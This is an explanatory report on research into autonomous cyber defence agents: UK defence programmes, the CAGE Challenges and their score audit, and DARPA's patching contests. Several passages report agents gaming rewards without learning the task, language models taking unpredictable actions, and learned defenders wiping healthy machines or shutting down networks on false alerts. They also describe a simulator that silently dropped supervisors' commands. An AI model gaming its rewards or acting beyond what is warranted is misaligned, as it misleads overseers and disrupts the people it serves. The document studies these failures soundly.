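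Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, from the programme's final year, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research. Just under £10 million went to 33 projects on agents that choose a response. Other projects worked on understanding attacks or tried riskier ideas. In one of the riskier projects, the University of Exeter set out to train living neurons, grown from stem cells, to defend a simulated network.

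An early task compared a reinforcement-learning agent with fixed rules written by the developers and an experienced analyst. The newsletter calls it the first known ARCD demonstration of a learned defender outperforming a rules-based one. But the agent earned a higher average reward in only about half the cases, so the two were roughly level on that measure. The agent was, however, easier to adapt. When the developers added more defensive actions, it soon learned to use them almost perfectly, while adapting the rules would have taken too much work even for this simple problem. The agent also coped with a network misconfiguration that the rules had missed.

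In the most developed project, Wilson, Menzies and colleagues built a simulator of the system that controls a ship's machinery and trained several agents to protect it together (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, 2024). The version described in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) covers propulsion and chilled water. For any component, the defender can contain the infection, eradicate it, restore the component to service or wait.

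A single agent rarely won an episode in this simulator, but a team of agents won more than 95% of the time, even with only three quarters of the alerts. The agents also divided the work without being told to, with one mostly containing infections and another mostly removing them. This is close to the AICA roadmap's final test, in which agents together resolve a compromise that none could handle alone. But the agents worked in a simplified model, against combinations of only two attack strategies, and without the stealth and trustworthiness that were also goals for that phase of the roadmap.

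### From simulators to representative equipment

The consultancy BMT then moved the ship's agents onto a Dstl test system that closely resembles the Royal Navy's control system. Dstl wrote software to translate between the agents and the equipment, and much of the work had to be done at Dstl's Porton Down site because it was classified. Frazer-Nash believes this was the first automated cyber defence of a military industrial control system. The newsletter reports a successful deployment but gives no success rate against attacks, so it is stronger evidence that the agents can run on realistic equipment than that they can defend it.

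The company Exalens designed its Virtual Incident Response Agent for equipment with no cyber expert nearby, which was closer to the situation the NATO group had described. To gain time for a full repair, the agent analyses alerts and then either contains the attack or recommends a step to an operator without specialist training. During a real attack on a test bench with a small robot, sensors and laptops, it blocked only the connections between the attacking and target machines. Exalens and Frazer-Nash later installed it on a Dstl drone system. The first field trials showed that the agent could work with the drone's systems, and the developers scheduled a final demonstration for January 2025. They also planned to give it rules of engagement, as the AICA design had proposed.

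The agents made less progress towards the roadmap's test for adaptive learning. BAE Systems, which studied how attackers could exploit these agents, noted that in many real situations a defender cannot learn once it is in service. BMT and Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP) tried methods meant to help agents adapt faster. One method handled unfamiliar tasks better than the standard algorithm, but such methods often needed more data to retrain, when the aim was to learn within a few attempts. Another company, Trustworthy AI, tried to make retraining unnecessary by training its agents on 60 different network layouts. The agents could then defend 20 layouts they had not seen.

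ADSP also tested GPT-4, a language model since overtaken by newer ones, without training it on the task. It won 90% of episodes in the ship simulator and 100% in PrimAITE, the programme's general simulator. The company Tulpa gave several language models different roles in one team, and their average score was −125.4, compared with −273 for a reinforcement-learning agent (a score closer to zero is better). But Tulpa found that the models' reasoning often led to unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and concluded that this limits their use where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent with a good average score could still stop a ship's engines with one bad action.

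### What the independent evaluation measured

Decision Lab, an ARCD supplier, found that some agents' average reward rose during training even though they were not learning to complete their task. Cambridge Consultants addressed this by rewarding the outcome of the mission itself. Its agents, which defended a convoy of supply vehicles, earned five points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, four for one that arrived late with its cargo, two for one that arrived without it and none for one that never arrived. However, an agent rewarded this way gets nothing until the journey ends, so it is hard for it to learn which of its many actions helped. These agents did better than agents that acted at random, but that is a weak test.

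QinetiQ's evaluators also scored agents by the success of the mission. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025), they tested agents on a model of a military communication network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. They first measured how well the network served its users with no attack and no defence, then how much damage an attack did and how far the agent could restore the network. They also ran the agent with no attacker present, to see whether its responses harmed the mission. This check is valuable because an agent that keeps isolating healthy machines could do more damage over a year than an occasional intruder.

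The evaluators moved the best agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a more realistic network of virtual machines. They found that the two environments were set up differently, and concluded that more varied training could make later agents more robust. QinetiQ's account gives no scores, so how much performance the agent lost in the move is unknown. The company wrote that, before deploying agents, the armed forces still needed standards for accepting them, better ways for agents and human operators to work together, and tools for connecting agents to operational systems. The developers of AICAproto21 had already had trouble connecting it to outside systems.

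### When plain rules are better

Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), researchers from Dstl, the Alan Turing Institute and several of the companies, drew practical advice from this work in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*. They advise readers to ask first whether they could easily write down the steps to a solution. If so, fixed rules are probably better, because they are simpler, easier to understand and often more efficient. The playbook for password theft is an example of such rules.

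Reinforcement learning is suitable when two further conditions hold: nobody has a complete and accurate model of the environment, so the agent has to explore, and the problem requires a sequence of actions in which early steps affect later ones. If the defender only has to choose one action, a simpler learning method will do.

Whether the ship's defender needs learning is harder to judge. An engineer could write a rule that applies the steps in published incident-handling guidance (contain, eradicate and recover) in order to any component that raises an alert. Learning is worthwhile only if the defender must choose between several infected components, or act on incomplete alerts, better than that rule would. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison is between two learning methods, so it does not show whether learning outperforms such a rule.

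Mavroudis and colleagues are even more cautious about training several agents at once. During training, each agent tries a random action with probability ε, so the probability that at least one of n agents does so at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, this is about 65%, so at most steps the agents are learning from a team in which at least one member is acting randomly. Trained agents can also interfere with each other, for example by changing the same firewall's access list simultaneously and leaving a gap. The guidelines recommend several agents mainly for large or fragmented networks and for systems that must keep working when some agents fail. Warship and battlefield networks fit this description, unlike many office networks.

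The guidelines also say that agents that recommend actions are easier to adopt than fully autonomous ones, and warn that an agent that keeps learning in service is much harder to check and trust. Equipment already in service may have no point where an agent can read traffic or issue a command.

### What the armed forces took up

The newsletter's list of near-term uses follows the same pattern. It includes a program that imitates ordinary users' network traffic and an attacking agent, both for the Defence Cyber Range, where the military trains and tests, as well as tools that help analysts understand a network, one of which identifies the most important devices from their traffic. None of these responds to attacks. For agents that do, the programme was still testing how much autonomy military users would accept. Tulpa built a console where users could supervise and correct simulated agents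 at different levels of independence, and used the work to plan a route to "full auto". Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) says the research showed that autonomous responses were feasible and identified the main obstacles to using them on real networks.

In July 2025 Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a two-year contract for a successor, Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) says the project is meant to advance research into cyber situational awareness (knowledge of what is happening on a network) for human users or future teams of people and AI. The company says the project will turn ARCD concepts into operational capability, but the contract puts awareness first, and an agent that responds on its own would be a later step.

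Research on such agents continued. Dstl, DARPA and Canada's defence department agreed in 2024 to work together on AI and cyber security, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) still gives fully autonomous defence as the goal. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which Dstl and the NCSC funded in support of ARCD, tests its methods on abstract simulations and calls for evidence of agents' performance, reliability and risks before anyone deploys them. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), one of the core difficulties is still building a training environment that represents a real network accurately enough and runs efficiently.

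## Agents trained in simulation for the CAGE Challenges

Many researchers outside the military programmes train their agents in CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), a free simulator. It represents a network as a collection of facts about files, processes, connections and logged-in users. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that each action has conditions the facts must meet and effects that change them. For example, an attacker has to find a service on a machine before exploiting it, and a successful exploit gives the attacker a session on that machine. No real malware runs, so an agent can practise on thousands of attacks using few resources. CybORG also has an emulation mode that tests trained agents on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, but its developers did not release it, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023).

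### Four contests

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has used CybORG for four public contests, the CAGE Challenges. Entrants submit a blue agent, and the organisers score it against scripted red agents. In the first two contests, in 2021 and 2022, one agent defended a small office network, and in the third a team of agents defended a network of drones, as *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes. The fourth, CAGE 4, ran from February to May 2024.

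The early scores looked excellent. In the first contest, the defender lost 10 points for each step that an operational server was compromised. The winning agent lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the more damaging of two active attackers, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Entrants could train against the same attackers that the organisers used for scoring. The winner of the second contest, a team from Cardiff University, trained one policy for each of two attackers and used a rule to guess which one the agent was facing. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) made both attackers skip about half their turns at random. This should have made them easier to stop, but in the worst case the Cardiff agent's losses grew by 1,982%, because the rule misidentified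 the slowed attacker and the agent applied the wrong policy.

CAGE 4 was harder to memorise because the number of machines in each zone of the network changes from one episode to the next. In the scenario of TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a country called Guilder attacks the base from which its neighbour Florin coordinates drone patrols. Five blue agents defend seven zones of the base's network and can send one another only eight bits per message. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the blue agents can never expel it completely. Simulated employees, called green agents, work on every machine and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email.

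### The learning problem

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, treat CAGE 4 as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In such a problem several agents act on separate and incomplete information, and the next state depends only on the current state and what the agents do. The formal definition is

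M = (I, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, b₀)

I is the set of agents, S the set of possible network states and A the set of joint actions, each with one action per agent. T gives the probability of each next state and includes the behaviour of the attackers and employees. Ω is the set of possible observations, O determines which of them the agents receive, R is the reward and b₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states.

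At each step, agent i has a history hᵢ of its own observations and uses its policy πᵢ(a | hᵢ) to choose an action. The team's task is to find the five policies that maximise the expected total reward over the 500 steps of an episode:

J(π₁, …, π₅) = E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s₅₀₀, a₅₀₀)]

Every reward in CAGE 4 is zero or negative, so a perfect score is 0. The published score is the total reward per episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

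All five agents receive the same reward, which makes learning difficult. An agent that has just restored a machine may see the reward fall because of an attack in a zone it cannot observe. The agent that defends headquarters also has to choose among more than 200 possible actions. CybORG reports each alert only once, so an agent without memory cannot use an alert in later decisions.

### One alert and its possible responses

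Suppose an agent receives an alert about a malicious process on one machine in Operational Zone A. The alert may be false, since each ordinary employee action has a 1% chance of triggering a false alert. The agent's main options are as follows.

| Action | Steps | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Collects new alerts | None |
| Analyse | 2 | Searches the machine for malicious files | None |
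| Deploy a decoy | 2 | Starts a fake service that only an attacker would contact | None |
| Remove | 3 | Stops malicious processes, but fails if the attacker has full control | None |
| Restore | 5 | Returns the machine to a clean state | 1 point, plus any work the employee loses |
| Block traffic | 1 | Cuts the connection to another zone | Penalties for any legitimate connections that fail |

An action with no direct penalty still takes time, which the attacker can use, and the number of points the defender can lose in that time depends on the phase of the mission. While the zone's own mission is under way, the defender loses 10 points each time an employee tries to work and fails, or the attacker completes "Impact", the action that stops a service. In the first phase, the defender loses 1 point for each.

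Let p be the probability that the alert is real. Assume that Analyse always gives the right answer, that an attacker with full control completes one Impact while it runs, and that the employee tries to work once during a Restore. During the mission, restoring at once loses 1 + 10 = 11 points. Analysing first loses 10 + 11 = 21 points if the alert is real and nothing if it is false, so the expected loss is 21p. The agent should restore at once only if p is above 11/21, or about 52%. In the first phase, the expected losses are 2 and 3p, so the threshold rises to 67%.

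Without doing this arithmetic explicitly, a trained agent has to learn from the rewards that the same alert justifies a more drastic response during the mission than at other times.

### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Two agents have become the standard of comparison for CAGE 4. King and colleagues' agent, KEEP, represents the network as a graph. Its nodes are machines, files, open connections and subnets, and its links show which of these belong together or can communicate. In each layer of KEEP's neural network, a node's new description is

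h′ᵥ = σ(W · mean(hᵤ) + b)

where u runs over node v and its neighbours, W and b are learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, each node's description contains information from nodes up to two links away. KEEP adds a summary of the whole graph, then calculates a probability for each possible action on each machine. The same weights apply to every node, so a new machine adds options without requiring new training. In tests on the second contest's network, changing the order in which the simulator listed the machines altered such an agent's score by less than 2%. A version that expected a fixed order did about as badly as random play.

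King and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train five copies independently, one for each blue agent. In PPO, an agent plays a batch of episodes and compares the result of each action with a prediction from a second network, the critic. It then makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely, changing the policy only in small steps so that one unusual batch does not ruin it.

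H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, divides each agent's job between a master policy and specialised sub-policies. The master policy is a hand-written rule that calls the Recover policy if a machine shows signs of compromise, such as a malicious file, and the Investigate policy otherwise. Recover chooses which machine to clean and how, while Investigate chooses where to look next. With the master rule fixed, the researchers trained both sub-policies with PPO on 30 versions of the network. They gave each agent its own critic, whose input covered only that agent's zones. They also added a memory of past alerts and signs of compromise, which greatly improved the scores of the agents they tried it on.

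Much of H-MARL Expert's success came from human knowledge. When Singh and colleagues replaced their hand-written rule for choosing between sub-policies with a trained master policy, the average score fell from −129.53 to −181.62. The trained policy did better than the rule only when they added a third sub-policy to block traffic, because they could not write a good fixed rule for when to use it.

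Entries that drew on human knowledge also did best in the contest. The winner scored −113.81, while KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68. King and colleagues describe KEEP as the best entry that did not rely on hand-written heuristics. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that the four teams above KEEP never released their code. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which came after the contest, became the reference defenders because other researchers could run them.

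### What the scores contain

Rice and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted to measure how much a human supervisor adds to a trained agent. They first had to find out what a CAGE 4 score measures, and they published the resulting audit in November 2026. They ran the released versions of both agents and recorded what each agent ordered, what the simulator did and, in many runs, which machines were really infected.

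KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, both within the margin of error of their published scores. A team that does nothing scores −6,592.68, so both agents prevent at least 97% of the possible loss against the standard attacker.

CybORG deducts one point from the team's score for every Restore, a penalty that TTCP's published reward tables do not list. In the run that Rice and colleagues used as their baseline, KEEP scored −187.32 and ordered about 77 Restores per episode, so the penalty made up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert scored −136.43 and ordered about 37. The difference in Restores accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them. If there were no penalty and both agents behaved as before, they would score about −110 and −99.

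A penalty for wiping machines is reasonable because it represents downtime, but CAGE 4 already penalises the work that employees lose during a Restore. Nobody derived the extra one-point penalty from the cost of a real outage, so the ranking of two defenders can depend on a number that the simulator's designers picked. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn more generally that reward functions that combine many such penalties can push agents towards riskier policies.

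The total score also hides many false positives. Only 45.6% of KEEP's Restores hit a machine that was infected just before the Restore finished, so it wiped a clean machine about 42 times per episode. An agent that did this in a company would soon lose the staff's trust, however good its average score.

Chance has a large effect too. KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities it has calculated. The contest's evaluation program fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not the ones that the agent uses, so the same agent can get different scores on the same episodes. Rice and colleagues separated the two sources of variation. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between repeated runs of the same episode and 21.03 between episodes, so the agent's own draws account for

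59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

of the variance in a single episode's result. A few episodes with very large swings contribute much of this. Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the noise to a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert. It is probably not enough to separate the top two entries in the contest, which were 4.65 points apart. Removing the randomness does not help, because KEEP's score falls to −552.22 if it always takes the action it rates most probable.

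Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired several faults in KEEP's published training program, including one that gave every training episode the same network layout, and then trained the agent from scratch three times. The three new agents scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only one matched the released version.

### Commands that disappear

The audit's most important finding for human oversight is that the CAGE 4 simulator gives no error message when it discards a command sent to a busy agent. Actions take between one and five steps, and TTCP's rules require agents to wait for one to finish before ordering another. When the simulator discards a command, it records that the agent slept, and it still deducts a point if the command was a Restore. The maintainers say that discarding the command is intended, but the agent observations, as TTCP documents them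 for entrants, do not show whether an agent is busy.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid giving orders while an earlier action is still running, because their developers found a signal elsewhere in the simulator's output that shows when an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check for this signal, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 145.98, almost entirely from penalties for Restores that never happened. Other researchers tested language models in CAGE 4 for *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), and those models also gave orders before an earlier action had finished.

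A supervisor's commands bypass the agent's check. Rice and colleagues wrote a scripted supervisor with an exact list of the infected machines, which it ordered the agent to Restore. When it sent orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with the KEEP agent and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. About 99% took effect when it waited until the agent was free.

Those figures come from runs against a more destructive attacker, where waiting improved the scores by 172.7 and 316.3 points. Against the standard attacker, waiting improved them by 25.3 and 27.6 points. In those runs, the supervisor that did not wait gave only correct orders, yet H-MARL Expert scored 24.3 points worse with it than with no supervisor. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that human intervention harms the defence. Before they found the fault, Rice and colleagues drew mistaken conclusions of this kind, including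 that H-MARL Expert was much harder to direct than KEEP.

No people took part in these tests, so they don't show how well a human supervisor would do, but they do show that putting a person on the loop achieves little unless the system confirms that it has carried out the person's orders. With KEEP, storing an order until the agent was free worked about as well as waiting, and with H-MARL Expert it worked slightly worse. Neither method lets a supervisor stop a mistake in progress, because nobody can cancel an action in CAGE 4 once it has begun.

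### A small change in the attacker

Rice and colleagues named the more destructive attacker Wrecker. It uses the same techniques as the standard attacker but prioritises them differently. Once it has found a service, it is more likely to attack immediately than to keep exploring. After taking full control of a machine, it spends most of its time disrupting services, and it often returns to machines it already controls.

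Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the loss in each case. Part of the fall occurred because Wrecker does more harm to any defender. But the audit included a simple rule that was given the list of infected machines and restored them, and the audit's figures imply that this rule would score about −275 against Wrecker. A defender that could locate the attacker could therefore have avoided most of the extra loss. Better detection might help as much as a better policy for choosing responses.

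Other changes did much less damage. KEEP scored between −98.52 and −205.66 against eight further attackers, and it did better against most of them than against the standard one. Singh and colleagues had tested H-MARL Expert against an attacker that concentrated on the critical service, and the agent's score fell only to −173.17. These agents can cope with some unfamiliar opponents, but their average score against one scripted attacker does not show which ones. A real attacker can try different approaches and repeat the most harmful, so the worst result is a better guide to reliability than the average. H-MARL Expert still scored higher than KEEP against Wrecker, so the contest can help researchers compare methods, even though its scores do not predict losses on a real network.

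### Moving agents out of the simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and a real one. The second is the way designers turn the defender's job into observations, actions and rewards. A badly chosen penalty for the Restore action would fall under the second. An agent can also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave unpredictably elsewhere.

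Even moving between simulators is difficult, because each describes networks and actions differently. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) translated these descriptions so that attacking agents could move among four platforms, including to emulated networks, without retraining. When the platforms were very similar, the agents performed as well as before. In another case, their win rate fell from 60.5% on the platform where they were trained to 45.2% after the move. The test covered attackers, whereas a defender must also avoid disrupting legitimate users.

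In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator other than CybORG, then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. All the earlier tests they found on emulated networks had used fewer than ten machines. An automated attacker worked for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. The researchers measured both the harm from the attack and the disruption caused by the defence.

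They compared two learned agents with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, with doing nothing and with five people experienced in log analysis. One of the learned agents had trained with perfectly accurate alerts, and the other with false and missing alerts at a rate of 1%. The focused attacker took the shortest route to a payroll server, while the exploring one roamed more widely. These were the average costs with employees present:

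| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with accurate alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with 1% errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The agents could still stop the attacker after the move. Against the exploring attacker, damage from the attack itself fell from 10,875 with no defence to 1,815 with the first learned agent and 3,032 with the second. The agents also coped when the researchers removed machines from the network, one of the main aims of the design.

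The agents no longer handled false alerts well. The one trained with accurate alerts treated ordinary work as an attack and shut down so much of the network that it incurred a higher penalty than doing nothing would have. Training with inaccurate alerts helped considerably, but the actual false alert rate with employees present was 3.3%, more than three times the rate in training. Against the focused attacker, which compromised few valuable machines, even the better agent incurred twice the penalty of doing nothing.

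The human defenders did best against the exploring attacker because they ignored most false alerts and so caused much less disruption. Only two people faced that attacker and three faced the other, so their exact averages are unreliable, but their lead of nearly 6,000 points over the better agent is large. Nyberg and colleagues concluded that their approach was still far from practical for a real organisation. The result supports keeping a person in the loop for shutdowns, at least when the attack takes two hours and the person has time to examine the alerts.

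Another approach is to train on the more realistic network from the start, but this is slow because real programs take time to run. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) shortens training by having the agent learn a model of how the network behaves and do most of its practice inside that model. The test network runs real software with real vulnerabilities, and simulated users generate activity. The paper avoids transfer from simulators because, in earlier experiments, success rates after a move to emulation were as low as 66%. It also states that its "operational network" is not a production network with real attackers and users. Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

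## DARPA's two contests for machines that find and repair software flaws

Machines have repaired software without human help in two DARPA contests, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The machines' task was to fix flaws before an attacker exploited them, whereas the CAGE agents hunt an intruder through a network. The entrants, called cyber reasoning systems, searched programs for flaws, proved that a flaw was real by triggering it, and wrote a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. They were complete working systems, and their developers could not intervene during the finals.

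### The rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven machines competed in the final, which lasted 96 rounds. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain the scoring in *House Rules*. Every machine ran its own copies of the same small network services, which programmers had written for the contest with flaws built in. A machine could attack a rival's copy with a "proof of vulnerability", an interaction that made the program crash in a controlled way or leak secret data. It could also replace its own copy with a patched one. In each round, each service earned

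score = availability × security × evaluation

The organisers scored each service by multiplying three terms, called availability, security and evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 1, so a program that did nothing useful scored zero however secure it was. It fell if the patched program failed tests of its normal functions or needed over 5% more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the machine had successfully attacked through that service.

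When a machine patched a service, that service scored zero for the round, and rivals could download the new version and look for flaws in it. The organisers wanted to reproduce the pressure on real companies, which rarely tolerate downtime.

### Why a machine might leave a flaw unpatched

Suppose a machine has a perfect patch ready for a flaw in one of its services, and nobody has attacked that service. The service earns the machine 2 points per round, leaving aside the machine's own attacks. If the machine patches now, it loses those 2 points for one round. If it waits and a rival breaks in, it loses 1 point in the round of the attack and 2 in the next round, when it installs the patch.

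| Strategy | Points lost if no attack succeeds | Points lost if an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 2 | 2 |
| Patch only after an attack | 0 | 3 |

If a rival has probability q of ever successfully attacking a service, waiting to patch it loses 3q points on average, so waiting is better when q is below 2/3. In the final, rivals proved only 20 of 82 services (24%) vulnerable, so waiting would have lost about 0.7 points per service. Price and colleagues also concluded that machines would have scored more by patching only in response to attacks.

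The calculation assumes that the machine notices the attack at once and a successful attack does no lasting harm. The second assumption holds only in a game, because a company cannot get stolen customer records back by patching the server.

Some machines patched far more than this. One replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. If a patched service then performed badly, the machine restored the flawed original. In some cases it removed a patch that was working well, because an unrelated service was slowing down the whole computer.

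### Mayhem

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points (the published totals multiply each score by 100). In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) recalculated the results from DARPA's raw data and found that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points and come third. That estimate may be somewhat high, because an attack that failed against patched services might have worked against an unpatched one. Mayhem won even though delays in receiving data left it inactive for about the last 30 rounds.

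The result partly reflects the rules, which penalised an unpatched flaw only if a rival found it. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) suggests another possible reason, that automated patching harmed availability too much to be viable at the time. Price and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that at least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty replacements.

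Mayhem then became the first machine invited to play against human teams in the main contest at the DEF CON hacking conference (DARPA, 2016), where it finished last. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) proposed adding human assistance to such systems because fully autonomous ones are limited by the techniques built into them.

After Mayhem won the contest for autonomous machines, ForAllSecure sold it as a tool for finding flaws. According to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, the US Air Force, Navy and Army and the internet company Cloudflare used it, and the Pentagon awarded a $45 million contract to extend its use on military software. Mayhem found flaws in the control software of a passenger plane, among other products. ForAllSecure's chief executive, David Brumley, said the tool was meant to make human experts more productive, not to replace them.

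### How the AI Cyber Challenge finalists worked

The second contest used real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and the organisers planted most of the flaws. It also removed the main difficulty of the first contest, because the systems submitted their patches for scoring instead of installing them on running services. A bad patch lost points but did not interrupt a service.

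Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the finalists' code and the contest's records. Several of these researchers had competed, including members of the winning team. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Most finalists combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is thorough and inexpensive to run, but it works poorly when a program accepts only inputs that meet strict conditions. Random changes to a PDF file, for example, mostly produce files that the program rejects. A language model can read the code that checks the file and write a short script that generates valid ones. Five teams also passed the model's failed attempts to trigger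 a flaw to the fuzzer, since an input that almost triggers one is a good starting point for random changes.

The models helped most when the system had to examine a recent change to a program instead of the whole program. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and 15 of these flaws were in recent changes.

A model received the crash report, searched the code for the cause and drafted a patch. The system then rebuilt the program and ran the crashing input again. All but one of the systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again. Atlantis, the winning system, had eight different patching agents and stopped once one produced a patch that passed. Buttercup, the second-placed system, built by the security company Trail of Bits, used four agents to find the cause, choose a strategy,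 write the patch and analyse failures, with one agent for each task.

### What the finalists achieved

These are the combined results of all the teams, from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
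| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

In the final, teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although this figure includes a lot of duplicated work and the search for real flaws.

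The real flaws, which nobody had planted, are better evidence of practical value. DARPA reported 11 patches for them, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

Atlantis beat Buttercup by 392.8 points to 219.4, largely because it kept working throughout, while Buttercup and the third-placed system performed worse from midway. The likely cause was Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Another finalist's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Administrators routinely deal with full disks, but the rules did not allow them to step in. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winner's patching system, points out that any failure could therefore stop a system for good.

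### What software maintainers adopted

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used them on important real programs. The teams first had to adapt their systems, for instance to write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000.

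Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

Several members of the winning team moved to Microsoft and worked on a successor called MDASH. Microsoft's security engineers were using it by May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In a pilot with GitHub, MDASH produced thousands of raw findings for six open-source projects. The companies reduced these to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

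Trail of Bits started a larger effort with OpenAI in June 2026. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), its engineers used OpenAI's models to examine 19 projects in the first week and proposed 64 changes, not all of them security fixes. Maintainers had already accepted 37. The engineers checked the models' findings before passing them on, and the maintainers decided what to accept. Trail of Bits' running count, *Issues found*, later reached 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision.

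Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs had become easy, and that most of the effort now went into confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. Much of this work falls on people who were already overworked. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects, who receive the most low-quality AI submissions, ranked burnout as their top concern.

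### Why this task suited autonomy

The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defensive work, unlike an attack, often gives no clear signal of success. Patching is a partial exception, because a system can reproduce a flaw by running the input that triggers it, then test a patch by running the same input again. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reports that the contest's patching task came with the source code, a working proof of the flaw and tests of the program's functions. A wrong attempt wastes some computing time, but nobody uses the patched program until its maintainers release it. An agent that shuts down a server during an attack can't test the shutdown on a copy first, and often can't tell afterwards whether it was necessary.

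This explains how the systems could run for days without supervision. However, the tests miss too many mistakes to justify releasing the patches without human review. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents that used language models from 2025, and had experts examine every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. The two top finalists did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong.

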